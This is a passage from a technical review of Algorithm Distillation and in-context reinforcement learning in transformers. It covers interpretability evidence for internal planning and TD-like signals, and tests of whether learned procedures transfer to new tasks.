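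Xie and colleagues extend a training result for linear attention from *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They prove that their weights minimize a loss based on TD errors in the limit as first the record and then the network grows without bound. They do not prove that gradient descent finds these weights. When they trained a three-layer version on 3,000 random variants of Boyan's chain, it learned to add the reward and the next value and subtract the current value. This pattern began to emerge only after attention had become fairly concentrated on matching states. They fixed some weight entries in advance so that the layers could not overwrite the features or rewards, whereas Wang and colleagues left every entry free to change.

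Their title refers to in-context reinforcement learning, but both the proofs and the experiments concern policy evaluation. They leave control, in which the network's output would determine the agent's actions, to future work. The finding that softmax attention can run a form of TD learning is therefore consistent with its poor results on SARSA, which is a different update with a different output.

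### The gap between these results and AD

Liang and Lai describe their training as inspired by AD, but they give the network the current value weights and train it to predict the updated ones. AD's transformer receives only observations, actions and rewards, and is trained only to predict the next action. Xie and colleagues write that when a network is trained on updated weights, the desired update rule is already present in the targets. In AD it is present only indirectly. An agent that always picks the action with the highest value behaves the same with weights (0.145, 0.5) as with weights twice as large, and many other weights also lead to the same choice, so a model can predict the agent's actions without recovering its weights.

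In principle, a transformer with the right weights can behave almost exactly like some reinforcement learning algorithms while using AD's input and output format. Lin and colleagues constructed transformers with ReLU attention that read a record of states, actions and rewards and closely approximate the choices of known algorithms, without receiving any value weights. For bandits in which an arm's payout is a linear function of its features, they covered Thompson sampling and LinUCB, a version of UCB that estimates this function by regression. For tasks with several states, they covered UCB-VI, which estimates how the environment works and then computes action values from that estimate, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Wang and colleagues object that the construction is overly complicated and that there is no evidence that training ever produces it.

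AD's transformer also has nowhere to store value weights between actions. Liang and Lai's outer program stores them and puts them into the next prompt. AD's transformer would have to recompute the values for every action, using only the episodes in its context. Wang and colleagues' construction shows one way to do this, starting from zero and running one update per layer.

The transformer that Laskin and colleagues used in the dark rooms had four layers, which would allow four such updates. If each square has its own value, a basic TD update passes value back by only one move, so four updates would reach squares at most four moves from the goal. The agent starts at the centre of the nine-by-nine room, and 40 of the 81 squares are further away than that. For about half of all goals, the starting square would therefore still have a value of zero, and the values would not indicate which way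 to go. But AD learned to play this room almost perfectly. If its transformer computes values at all, it must spread them faster, for example with a method like TD(λ), or by using coordinates to treat neighbouring squares alike. It could also do without value updates by remembering the rewarded square and walking there.

### How to test it

A better experiment would apply AD's loss to a source algorithm whose internal state the experimenters can reconstruct. They could record SARSA agents that always start with weights of zero, and make the context long enough to hold an agent's entire history since the start of its training. The agent's value weights would then be an exact function of the transformer's input. The agents should update only a few times, after batches of steps, so that a network with a few layers could carry out all the updates. They should also choose actions with probabilities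 that depend smoothly on the values, so that the actions give information about how far apart the values are as well as which is highest.

The experimenters could then edit a single reward in the context. In the worked example, changing the reward from 1 to 0 lowers the TD error from 1.45 to 0.45, so the value of the first action becomes 0.045 instead of 0.145. Suppose the only other action in that state has a value of zero, and the agent picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. The probability of the first action should fall from 0.536 to 0.511. A network that had learned to return to rewarded places should change its choices much more. A single edit would be weak evidence, but thousands of edits, including some to rewards several steps earlier, would show whether the network's choices match those that SARSA's updates would produce.

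The experimenters would test whether the network also computes value weights and TD errors internally by trying to decode them from its activations, then replacing them with another agent's and checking that the network's actions change accordingly. They would need to make the same measurements on an untrained network, since Mikulik and colleagues found that flexible decoders could often recover the right quantities even from randomly initialized networks. A network trained on the histories that Zisman and colleagues generated using noise would be another useful control, because the demonstrator in those histories has no value weights to recover.

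If the test failed, the experimenters could start with Liang and Lai's network, which is known to learn SARSA, and make it more like AD one step at a time. They could first remove the value weights from the prompt, then train on actions instead of updates, then switch to several layers of softmax attention, and finally replace the prepared features with raw observations. The step at which the network stopped carrying out the update would show which kind of help it needed.

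## What has been found inside trained networks

Liang and Lai could check what their network had learned by reading two small matrices. Networks that have several layers and take raw observations as input are too complicated for that, so researchers study their activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They look for activations that match some meaningful quantity, then alter them to see whether behaviour changes as expected. Researchers have done this for a network that plays a puzzle game, a large language model and a transformer trained by the DPT method, but there is almost no such work on AD's own transformer.

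### Inside AD's transformer

In an appendix, Laskin and colleagues plot attention maps for AD transformers trained from five random seeds. An attention map shows how much weight the network gives to each earlier step when it processes the current one. One set of maps shows the networks after 200 steps (4 episodes), when the context first fills up, and the other shows them after 1,900 steps (38 episodes). Laskin and colleagues conclude only that AD attends to tokens from several episodes when it predicts its next action.

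This agrees with Laskin and colleagues' experiments on context length, but it doesn't favour any one interpretation of AD, because each requires the model to use earlier episodes. A model that returns to rewarded squares has to find the reward in those episodes, a Bayesian model needs them to rule out squares, and a model that runs TD updates needs their transitions. An attention weight also shows only where information could have come from, not what information the network took from that step or whether later layers used it. Each of these transformers has four layers with four attention heads per layer, and the paper doesn't explain whether a map shows one of the 16 attention patterns or an average.

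Víctor Levoso Fernández, an independent researcher, proposed in *Algorithm Distillation Interpretability* to train an AD model on small gridworlds and work out whether it had learned reinforcement learning or something simpler. He wanted to test Marks's suspicion that the model explores by imitating an incompetent agent, and to see whether the answer changed with model size and the number of tasks. He thought the project was feasible because Laskin and colleagues had used only four layers, and he considered building on Joseph Bloom's tools for *decision transformer interpretability*, which studies a related kind of model in gridworlds.

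In a later proposal, *Out-of-context learning interpretability*, he writes that he trained a model to do the task in 2023, but he reports no findings from it. By then the project had become a backup plan, and he expected it to produce mostly "boring" results that would not generalize much. No one appears to have since published a circuit-level analysis of an AD-trained transformer, which would trace how particular components produce its actions.

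### The best-supported case of internal planning

Research on Sokoban gives an idea of what a convincing analysis would need. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network trained on this game by ordinary reinforcement learning, with no built-in search or model of the game. The network has three layers, and each layer's memory is an eight-by-eight grid with 32 numbers per square. It runs three rounds of computation, called ticks, before every move.

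Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets them influence its actions. This is close to the search that Hubinger and colleagues require of an optimizer. To test for planning, Bush and colleagues looked inside the network for two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left or right, or "never" if the move won't happen.

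They trained linear probes to read these facts from the network's memory. For each of the five possible answers, a linear probe takes the dot product of the 32 numbers g at a square with a separate vector w_k, then picks the answer with the highest result. It has only 160 parameters, so it is unlikely to do any planning of its own. These probes predicted future moves and pushes far better than probes that received only the visible board. Combined over all squares, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

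A successful probe shows that the network's memory correlates with its future moves. The two could correlate even if the network never used the information the probe picks out. For example, the network might have stored a fact about the layout of the walls that happens to correlate with certain routes. To find out whether the network acts on the information, Bush and colleagues had to change it and leave everything else the same.

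They did this in 400 specially designed levels, 200 to test the player's route and 200 to test a box's. Each level has a short route and a longer one, and the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory at each square on the short route, changing g to g + w_k. They added the vector for the desired direction at the start of the longer route. They counted a trial as successful only if the network then solved the level by the longer route.

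| Vectors added to the memory | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random control vectors as large as the trained ones also sent the network the long way in about three trials out of ten in most conditions. Crude interference with the short route is sometimes enough to redirect the network. The trained vectors redirected it much more often in every layer, so the network seems to use the information that the probes detect.

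Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network benefits from extra computation. They made it stand still for the first five steps of a level, which gave it 15 extra ticks without any new information about the puzzle. The plans that the probes read from its memory became more accurate from tick to tick. Over the first 50 million steps of training, the network's ability to solve more levels after such a pause developed together with the plans in its memory. Taufeeque and co-authors had already reported in 2024 that networks of this type improve with extra computation. That benefit alone could arise without planning, but its combination with readable plans and successful steering is much harder to explain unless the network plans.

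The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists of individual examples. In one, the probes first show a direct route for a box, then a longer one once the direct route turns out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues infer from such examples that the network searches forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and extends several routes at once.

Some of this may depend on the network's design, since a board-shaped memory and repeated ticks both suit a search through routes. Bush and colleagues report similar evidence for a different kind of network playing Sokoban and for the original kind playing a version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. They also cite Jenner and co-authors, who in 2024 found evidence of look-ahead in a trained chess network but did not investigate a wider ability to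 plan.

### TD-like signals in a language model

The Sokoban network does not have to learn from reward while it plays. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of such learning in Meta's language model Llama 3 70B.

In the first task, the model chooses Left or Right, which leads to a state called Apple or Orange but never gives points. It then chooses Left or Right again and receives points. The prompt contains everything that has happened so far. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes to help it explore. It scored well above chance and often found the best sequence of choices, while the smaller 8B version scored about at chance.

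The two steps make it possible to distinguish a TD error from surprise about a reward. Suppose a learner values Orange at 5 points and the choice that leads there at only 2, with a discount factor of 0.9. When it arrives in Orange, its TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, although it has not earned any points. A learner that predicts only immediate rewards would have correctly predicted no points for this step, so its error would be zero.

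Llama's choices fitted Q-learning, which updates the value of each action using TD errors, better than a version that ignores later rewards. Demircan and colleagues scored several models of Llama's behaviour by negative log-likelihood, where lower is better. Q-learning scored 2,729, and the version that ignores later rewards scored 2,864. The difference averages 1.35 per run over 100 runs, which makes the choices in a typical run about four times as likely under Q-learning. That would be weak evidence from a single run, but it is strong evidence across all 100. A model that repeated earlier choices scored 5,745, worse than guessing.

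Behaviour that resembles Q-learning need not come from TD errors, so Demircan and colleagues also looked inside. After each of Llama's 80 layers, a token is represented by a vector h of 8,192 numbers, which mixes many kinds of information together. They separated it with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites h as a list of features z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds an approximation ĥ from the list. Its training minimizes

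‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁²

where the first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector and the second penalizes having many active features. They trained a separate autoencoder for every layer and task, then compared the features with the TD errors of a Q-learning agent.

The feature that best matched the TD error in the first task was in layer 34. Its correlation with the TD error was 0.58, so a linear relation accounts for about a third of the feature's variation. The feature also jumped when Demircan and colleagues changed the rewards or where the choices led halfway through a run, as a TD error would. But they picked the best match from a large number of features, which makes a high correlation easier to find.

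Their interventions help with this problem. When they set the TD-like feature to zero before each choice, Llama earned less reward and behaved less like a Q-learner. Setting the layer's least TD-like feature to zero did not make its choices less like Q-learning. When they multiplied the TD-like feature by −10, later features matched values and TD errors less closely.

The second task resembles AD. Demircan and colleagues recorded 50 Q-learning agents as they learned to reach a goal in a five-by-five grid, and Llama had to predict each agent's next move from its history. Its predictions improved as the history grew but were worse when the rewards in the prompt were random, so Llama was not just continuing familiar sequences of moves. This time several features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD errors. Removing four of them made the predictions clearly worse, while removing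 four control features had little effect.

This task's results show that a transformer can compute something like a learner's TD errors when it predicts that learner's actions, which is what the strongest reading of AD requires. However, Llama is much larger than AD's transformer and was trained on a lot of text about learners. Its features may also describe the agent in the prompt rather than drive any learning by Llama itself. The first task is better evidence about whether they drive learning, because Llama's own choices earned the points there.

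In the third task, which had no rewards, Llama was given a random walk among 15 named places, arranged in three tightly connected groups, and had to predict the next place. TD learning can also estimate how often each place will come up in the future, and the features matched this kind of TD error (0.60) much better than they matched surprise at the next place (0.18). Removing the best-matching feature, in layer 64, cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy is about 25%, because the walk picks at random among about four neighbours, and guessing among all 15 places would give about 7%. Llama therefore kept most of its ability without the feature, and the TD-like signal soon reappeared in later layers.

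These interventions provide weaker evidence than those in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues made their network take a route the researchers had chosen, but Demircan and colleagues mostly showed that removing a feature hurts performance, which could be true of any useful feature. The least TD-like feature is a weak control because it may do nothing in these tasks. A better control would be a feature that is just as active but tracks something else, such as the most recent reward. A stronger test would increase the TD feature after one particular choice and check whether Llama becomes more likely to repeat that choice, and only that one.

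Demircan and colleagues suggest that induction heads might help Llama compute these signals, but they don't claim to know how it does so. These attention heads do much the same lookup as the layer Zisman and colleagues built into their transformer.

### A transformer that finds its way from memory

Fang and Rajan (2025) give the most detailed analysis of an in-context reinforcement learner in *From Memories to Maps*. They trained three-layer transformers with the DPT method, which in theory amounts to posterior sampling, and tried to work out in full how the best one chooses its actions.

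The network's input is a record of exploration by another policy, mostly a random walk. Each memory token contains the state before a move, the action, the state after it and the reward. A final token, the query, contains only the agent's current state, and the network has to output the best action for that state. Memory tokens can use information from earlier memory tokens but not from the query.

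One set of tasks takes place in a five-by-five grid with a hidden reward. In Dark Room the agent is given its coordinates, but here each square is identified by a code of ten random numbers. The codes are new in each task, so the network has to work out from the record which squares are next to each other. Neighbouring squares have similar codes, which makes this easier.

The other tasks are mazes shaped like family trees. At each junction, the agent can move to the left or right child, go back to the parent or stay. The reward is at one of the dead ends, called leaves. The training mazes were missing some branches, and the test maze was a complete tree with seven levels and 127 states. The codes were again new in every task.

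In the grid, the transformer came close to the maximum return once its record contained a single reward, even from squares at least six moves from the goal. Fang and Rajan gave the same records to two standard Q-learning agents, one with a table of values and one with a neural network, and trained both until they stopped improving. Both did worse, which is unsurprising because they had to learn each task from scratch, whereas the transformer had trained on many grids.

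The transformer could also find shortcuts. When the record contained only one roundabout path to the reward, it took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, compared with about 2% for random choices. This route often crossed squares that did not appear in the record. A model that only replayed recorded moves could not have found these shortcuts.

Another difference from Q-learning in the mazes was that the transformer did much better from states that the explorer had visited only after the last reward. Suppose the explorer finds the reward and then climbs from junction B to its parent A for the first time. Q-learning passes value backwards along recorded moves, so it learns nothing about how to get from A to B. The transformer has learned in training that moving to a child undoes moving to the parent.

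### Tests for stored values and for planning

Fang and Rajan first checked whether the transformer stores the value of the current state, as we would expect if it used Q-learning or another TD method. With one reward at the goal, the value of a state is γ^d, where d is the number of moves to the goal. Linear probes recovered this value quite accurately in the grid, but they recovered γ^d even more accurately when d was the straight-line distance to the goal.

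For example, because the agent can't move diagonally, a square three columns and three rows from the goal is six moves away, but its straight-line distance is only 4.2. A square four columns away in the same row is four moves away by either measure. With γ = 0.8, the true values of the two squares are 0.26 and 0.41, while the values based on straight-line distance are 0.39 and 0.41. A network that stored the true values should fit them better than the straight-line ones. Fang and Rajan conclude that the probes were detecting the squares' locations.

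In the mazes, the probes could recover useful values only within two or three moves of the reward, although a route from one leaf to another can take 12 moves. These results make it unlikely that the network climbs a gradient of stored values, but they do not rule it out, because linear probes would miss values stored in a more complicated form.

Fang and Rajan next tested whether the network planned by simulating a route at decision time. If it did, the query should need information about the states between the agent and the goal. They used a gradient-based method to estimate how much each memory token influenced the chosen action. Tokens for states near the agent or the goal were influential, while those for states in between had little or no influence. They then blocked the query from attending to tokens that involved a given state on the route, one layer at a time. Hiding the intermediate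 states did not make the network's choices noticeably worse.

So the query does not trace the route when it chooses an action. But the memory tokens also exchange information with each other, and these tests did not alter that exchange. The network could work out part of the route during that exchange and store the result for the query to look up. Fang and Rajan propose an explanation of this kind for the network's behaviour in the mazes.

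### How the network solves the grid

Fang and Rajan propose that the network solves the grid in three stages:

1. The memory tokens combine information about neighbouring moves until each token contains the approximate position of its squares.
2. The query compares its own position with the goal's and computes the direction from one to the other.
3. The network picks the move that best fits this direction.

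For example, if the goal is three columns to the right and one row up, its direction is about 18 degrees above horizontal, so the network moves right.

Attention patterns and probes provide the evidence for the first stage. Memory tokens attend mainly to tokens about nearby squares in the first layer, and more widely in the second. By the second layer, a linear probe can read the agent's position from the query with a total error of less than one square. Positions can also be read from the memory tokens. The model forms this map of the room even when Fang and Rajan remove the rewards from the record, although it is not explicitly trained to do so.

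For the second stage, the direction to the goal could be read accurately from the second layer onwards. Hiding memory tokens from the query made almost no difference in the first and third layers, but in the second layer it made the network's choices worse if the hidden tokens were close to the agent or the goal. The comparison should happen in the second layer and should need those tokens.

The mechanism explains the shortcuts, since a direction can lead across squares that the explorer never visited. It also resembles Marks's rule of returning to the rewarded place, but the network must first build the map from unfamiliar codes. The final step works only because the room has no inner walls, since the direction would point the agent into any wall between it and the goal.

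### How the network solves the mazes

Trees, where a direction would be no use, allow another simplification. Only six of the 127 states, the junctions on the path from the root to the rewarded leaf, require a move to a child. In every other state except the rewarded leaf itself, the best move is back to the parent. The network has learned to make this move by default. When Fang and Rajan removed the rewards from the record, it nearly always went to the parent unless it was already at the root.

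The network therefore has to know whether it is on the path to the reward and, if so, which child comes next. Fang and Rajan think it does this as follows:

1. The memory tokens link recorded moves backwards from the reward to the root, and each token on this path acquires a tag.
2. The query looks for tagged tokens that involve its current state. If there are none, the network goes to the parent.
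3. If there is one, the network reads from it whether to go left or right.

Suppose the reward lies beyond B, the right child of A, and the record contains the move from B up to A. If the token for that move has a tag and also contains the reverse action, "right child", an agent at A can tell where to go.

To test the last two stages, Fang and Rajan restricted what the query could attend to in the final layer. The network's choices on the path stayed the same when the query could use only memory tokens involving its current state. They also stayed the same when the query was further limited to those tokens that were on the path, whether the recorded moves led towards the reward or away from it. The network's choices got worse when the query could use only tokens involving that state that were off the path.

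Fang and Rajan recovered both the tag and the reverse action from the memory tokens with linear probes. The tag became readable first for tokens near the reward and those farthest from it, and later for those in between. This fits a process that spreads out from the reward. The farthest tokens are easy to classify for a different reason. The root is six moves from the leaf, so any state more than six moves away can't be on the path.

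The reverse actions may also matter because some of them are recorded after the first reward. Memory tokens can use only earlier tokens, so the tag for a move recorded before that reward can't depend on where the reward was. But the explorer has to climb out of the rewarded leaf, so it always records at least part of the path again in reverse.

Fang and Rajan call this use of memory tokens caching, because the tokens hold both the original experience and results that the query can use later. Xie and colleagues' constructed network similarly keeps value estimates in the columns of its prompt. Caching could also help AD's transformer work around its lack of depth. The tree network marks a six-move path with only two layers of exchange between memory tokens, because it doesn't have to pass information back one move per layer. The third layer's exchange comes too late to affect the action.

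The evidence for these mechanisms is good but incomplete. Fang and Rajan's interventions hide information without replacing it. If moving a tag from the left branch to the right one made the agent turn right, the evidence would be comparable to that from the steering experiments in Sokoban. They also analysed only one selected network for each kind of task. For the mazes, they repeated several measurements with six layers and with codes that contained no information about distance, and found broadly similar internal maps and the same focus on tokens near the agent and the goal. They did not repeat the experiments that restricted the final layer.

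Neither mechanism looks like search as Hubinger and colleagues define it. In the grid, the network computes one direction. In a tree, only one path connects the root to the reward, so the network can mark that path without comparing it to alternatives. The marking resembles the backward half of planning, but it includes no step that scores candidate plans. Neither task requires such a step, so its absence is weak evidence about what training would produce on a harder task.

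### The evidence that is still missing

The table compares the published evidence for these networks with what exists for AD.

| Kind of evidence | Sokoban network | Llama 3 70B | Fang and Rajan's transformer | AD's transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable intermediate results | Future moves and pushes | Values and TD errors | Positions, directions and path tags | None published |
| Interventions on the inside | Steer it onto a chosen route | Removing features impairs it | Hiding memories impairs it | None published |
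| Gains from extra computation on the same input | Yes | No test | No test | No test |
| Signs that it compares plans | Individual examples | None | None | None published |

Laskin and colleagues found that deeper AD transformers perform better, but each was a separately trained network. In Sokoban, the same trained network improved when it had more time. That test is hard to run on an ordinary transformer, which always runs through its layers once per action. Adding idle moves would also add observations to its context, so any improvement might come from the extra information. One solution would be to distil learning histories into a recurrent network that can run extra ticks between moves. This is realistic because the LSTM that Laskin and colleagues trained learned in context.

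The task would have to change as well. In Dark Room, the agent's position and the goal's position determine the whole route once the goal is known. A probe could probably predict the agent's future moves from any network that stored both positions, whether or not the network had planned those moves. A room with hidden obstacles, like the one Kwon and colleagues used, would be more informative because the best route depends on which obstacles the agent has already hit. If the network plans, researchers should be able to read a route around those obstacles from its activations before the agent moves. They could then add a false obstacle to the network's internal map and see whether the agent takes the detour it would require.

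## Whether the learned procedure works outside its training tasks

No one seems to have traced how AD's transformer chooses its actions, so its behaviour on unfamiliar tasks is the best evidence of how general its procedure is. In 2022 Marks said he would change his mind if a model trained on Dark Room could learn in context to collect keys and unlock boxes. He would take that as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer with a reasonably general reinforcement learning algorithm.

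Dark Key-to-Door offers an easy version of this test. A model trained on Dark Room could play it without any change to the network, because the room, the moves and the observations are the same. A model that returns to the rewarded square and stays there would find the key, go back to it in every episode and stand on it until time ran out, for a return of about 1. A general learner would find that standing on the square no longer earns further reward and would start to look elsewhere, so its return should climb towards 2. The larger experiments that followed trained on more varied tasks than Laskin and colleagues had used and held some of them out, but they did not include this test.

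### Four degrees of novelty

From the mildest change to the most severe, a test can confront the agent with:

1. a new goal, in a room that otherwise works as before;
2. a new layout or new dynamics, for example walls in other places, weaker gravity or an "up" command that moves the agent left;
3. new observations and actions, such as a robot with a different body and different sensors;
4. a new kind of task, in which reward depends on something that never mattered in training, such as bringing two objects together.

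Under every reading of AD, the model should succeed with new goals, so the original results could not settle the dispute. Tests on new kinds of task should separate the readings. If the model learned only to return to a rewarded place, it will earn only what returning there can earn. If it is a Bayesian predictor whose prior contains no such task, it will act as if it faced the nearest familiar one. If it learned a general reinforcement learning algorithm, it should still improve, perhaps slowly. The imitation reading implies no particular result, because it concerns why a learner arose, not how widely that learner works.

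The learned procedure works on a new task only if the return rises over the episodes and the rise depends on the rewards. A high score alone is not enough. For example, a robot arm that has learned to turn handles may open an unfamiliar door at the first attempt without learning anything in context.

### New goals and new dynamics

Much of the later work uses Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Son and colleagues trained AD on one manipulation at a time and tested it with new positions of the object and the goal. It succeeded in 86% of tests for reaching, 88% for pushing, 96% for picking up and placing, 67% for sweeping and 73% for inserting a peg. The tests cover only new goals, but the setting is much harder than a grid because movements are continuous and episodes last 500 steps.

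They also used a version of Dark Room in which the goal never moves. The agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite one, and the tasks differ only in what each of the five commands does. There are 120 such assignments, and a tenth of them were used as test tasks. Remembering a rewarded place doesn't help here, but the agent doesn't need the reward either, because it sees its own coordinates and can find out what a command does by trying it. After some experimenting, it could walk the 16 squares to the goal within its 50 steps without having received any reward. Success in this room would therefore show that a model can work out unfamiliar dynamics from what it observes, but not that reward guides the learning.

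Son and colleagues designed their own method to avoid the slow updates that a distilled model inherits from its source. The same transformer also learns to predict the next observation, the reward and the remaining return. Before each move in the grid rooms, a program uses these predictions to simulate possible futures, keeps the ten most promising and takes the first step of the best one. The method beat plain AD in all of their grid rooms. In the five arm tasks, a version with a simpler search raised the average success rate only from AD's 82% to 84%.

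The planning here happens in code that the designers wrote, so it is not a learned optimizer. But one comparison is relevant to AD. A transformer that had learned to predict consequences, but acted without the planning program, did about as well as a model without those predictions. The transformer apparently had a usable model of the new task but did not plan with it. This is weak evidence against internal search in AD, because AD's loss penalizes playing better than the source, so training would have done little to encourage planning even in a network capable of it.

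In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained a single AD-style model on 87 tasks from four domains: Meta-World, simulated walking and running robots, two-handed manipulation, and industrial control. They made the training records by gradually removing noise from a demonstrator's actions, as Zisman and colleagues had done in the grid rooms. To test new dynamics, they raised or lowered gravity by 10%, made the medium around the robots more viscous, and gave the industrial tasks settings outside the training range. The model still came close to the demonstrator's performance, though it took longer to do so with the robots and ended slightly lower in the industrial tasks.

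The way the training records were made suggests how returns could rise without any help from the rewards. Each recorded action is (1 − ε) times the demonstrator's action plus ε times a random one. If the random part averages zero, a model that minimizes squared error will output (1 − ε) times the demonstrator's action. For example, if the demonstrator would push with a force of 0.8, the model outputs 0.4 when it estimates ε at 0.5, and 0.6 when it estimates ε at 0.25. In training, ε fell over the course of each record. A model that estimates the noise level from its recent behaviour, and predicts slightly less noise from then on, would therefore push harder with each episode, making a running robot run faster. Withholding the rewards would test this explanation, but the main experiments include no such run.

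### New combinations of familiar rules

In *XLand-100B*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024) set out to give AD the variety of tasks that earlier experiments lacked. Their grid world, XLand-MiniGrid, contains objects that the agent can pick up and put down. Each task has a hidden goal and may have hidden rules, for example that a new object replaces two particular objects when they are close together. An agent may have to trigger several rules in sequence before it can reach the goal. The larger of their two datasets holds the learning histories of 28,876 tasks with up to nine rules, and took 50,000 GPU-hours to produce. The smaller one holds 10,000 tasks that have a goal but no rules.

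These tasks resemble the keys and boxes in Marks's test more closely than any task in the original paper does. The objects also change position at the start of every episode, so going back to the place that gave a reward doesn't help. After training on the simpler dataset, AD still raised its average return on unseen tasks from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. With the larger dataset, it reached a similar level sooner.

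This counts against the shortcut as Marks first stated it, since the model must have carried over something other than a position. It does not rule out a similar shortcut, such as "go to the objects that were involved when the reward came". The goal is hidden, so the rewards should be the main clue to it in the simpler tasks. But Nikulin and colleagues did not run their main experiments with shuffled rewards, and some of the rise could come from a general shift from clumsy to skilled play.

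The improvement is also modest. The source agents ended with an average return of about 0.92 on the simpler training tasks. If the test tasks were equally hard, AD closed about a fifth of the gap between its starting return and theirs. With the larger dataset, AD's returns fell as the number of rules grew, even on its training tasks. It had not learned to solve the complicated tasks in training, so its trouble with them is not a failure of transfer.

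Nikulin and colleagues suggest that AD improved faster with the larger dataset because it had seen a wider range of tasks. AD copies the pace of its source agents, so it may instead have improved faster because the agents for that dataset needed little time. They had already practised on 65,000 tasks before the recording began, and many of their histories start at a high return.

All tasks share the same structure, a tree with the goal at the root and the rules as its branches, so a held-out task is a new arrangement of familiar parts. The same was true of Dark Key-to-Door. Its largest training set had 2,424 tasks, so each of the 81 key squares appeared in about 30 of them. Handling new arrangements is a form of generality, but Marks asked for a task whose parts were also new.

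### New kinds of task

Polubarov and colleagues also tested the first Vintix model on manipulation tasks it had not trained on. They describe one success and one failure from each of two domains. The model reached 47% of the demonstrator's score at unlocking a door with the robot arm and 31% at opening a door with two hands. It did no better than chance at picking an object out of a bin, and worse than chance at handling a kettle. They conclude that the model cannot yet handle significantly new tasks.

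Even the successes are hard to count as learning. The two-handed model stayed at 31%, which looks more like a skill carried over from other doors than improvement by trial and error. The same group later pointed out that the goal in the arm tasks moved between episodes, so earlier episodes could indicate which manipulation was required but not where the goal would be next.

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) switched from AD to DPT, using the demonstrator's actions as targets and shuffling the steps of each record. They trained the model on 209 tasks from ten domains, including driving and the heating and cooling of buildings, and held out 46 more. The shuffling removes one of the doubts about the first Vintix model, because a model trained on unordered records cannot have learned to continue a trend.

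With 2,500 steps of the demonstrator's play in context, the model scored between 78% and 102% of the demonstrator's level on unseen tasks in four of the ten domains. These are the best scores so far, but in-context learning seems to have contributed little to them. On training tasks in four domains, the model played almost as well as the demonstrator in its first episode, which left almost nothing to learn. On the held-out tasks, lengthening the demonstration from 500 steps to 4,000 helped in only three of the ten domains, and starting with an empty context worked about as well as starting with a demonstration in eight.

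The two exceptions were the unseen arm tasks and the unseen two-handed tasks, where the model had to perform manipulations it had never practised. On these, it did better with an expert demonstration than through its own trial and error. Polubarov and colleagues themselves say that such models are good at using what they know but still limited in exploration.

### New observations and actions

Both Vintix models have separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same format, and the groups share only the transformer between those layers. Neither model can run on tasks with an unfamiliar format, so neither can be tested on a new kind of body.

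The widest transfer on record comes from a 2023 workshop paper by Kirsch and co-authors. Moeini and colleagues report that the agent trained on tasks for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and could then solve Cartpole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. Kirsch's group created extra training tasks by randomly mixing the observations and the actions. No input has a fixed meaning in these tasks, so the agent has to infer from its context what its observations represent and what its actions do. Sinii and co-authors did something similar for discrete actions by representing each with a random vector.

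The Ant result is close to what a general learning procedure should achieve. It also suggests that most other models fail because their training never required them to handle unfamiliar inputs. But Cartpole is among the simplest control tasks, and random mixing may itself have trained the network on a broad family of tasks that includes Cartpole.

### A real learning rule that fails to transfer

In *One for All*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first theoretical construction for generalization across domains. Their transformer only estimates the values of states under a fixed policy and does not choose actions. They set its attention weights by hand so that each of its 30 layers performs one TD update, and training adjusted little more than the step size. The experiment therefore doesn't show what AD's training would produce. It is still useful because we know that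 this network runs a learning rule, and we can see how well that rule generalizes.

The network revises its estimate for a state s with

v_new(s) = v(s) + α Σ_k δ_k exp(s_k·s / T)

where δ_k is the TD error at the recorded state s_k and α is the step size. The exponential measures how similar the two states are, and the temperature T determines how quickly similarity falls off. Take two recorded states whose products with s are 10 and 5. At T = 10 the closer one counts 1.6 times as much as the other, and at T = 2.5 it counts 7.4 times as much. A high temperature suits tasks in which value changes gradually from state to state, and a low one suits tasks with sharp differences.

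He and colleagues trained the network on one of five Meta-World tasks and applied it to all five. Among the four tasks that involve placing or sliding objects, the TD error generally kept falling, but it diverged on the fifth, which involves pressing a button. The four tasks work well with a temperature of 10, while the button task needs about 2.5, and the network cannot change its temperature to suit the context. The test was also fairly easy, because all five tasks share the same robot arm and 39 input numbers, and He and colleagues scored only the early part of each episode, where values are easier to estimate.

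The table arranges the main results by what changed between training and testing.

| Experiment | Training | What changed in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues, plain AD | One arm task at a time | Positions of object and goal | 67% to 96% success |
| Polubarov and colleagues, *Vintix* | 87 tasks, 4 domains | Gravity, viscosity, industrial settings | Close to the demonstrator |
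| Nikulin and colleagues, simpler dataset | 10,000 grid tasks | Goal, from the same task generator | Return up from 0.28 to 0.4 |
| Polubarov and colleagues, *Vintix* | 87 tasks, 4 domains | Kind of manipulation | 47% and 31% in two cases, chance or worse in two |
| Polubarov and colleagues, *Vintix II* | 209 tasks, 10 domains | Held-out tasks of varying novelty | At least 78% of the demonstrator in 4 domains |
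| He and colleagues, hand-set weights | One arm task | Kind of manipulation | TD error falls among four tasks, diverges on the fifth |
| Kirsch and co-authors | Ant, with random mixing | Body, inputs and kind of task | Solves Cartpole |

### What failure and success can prove

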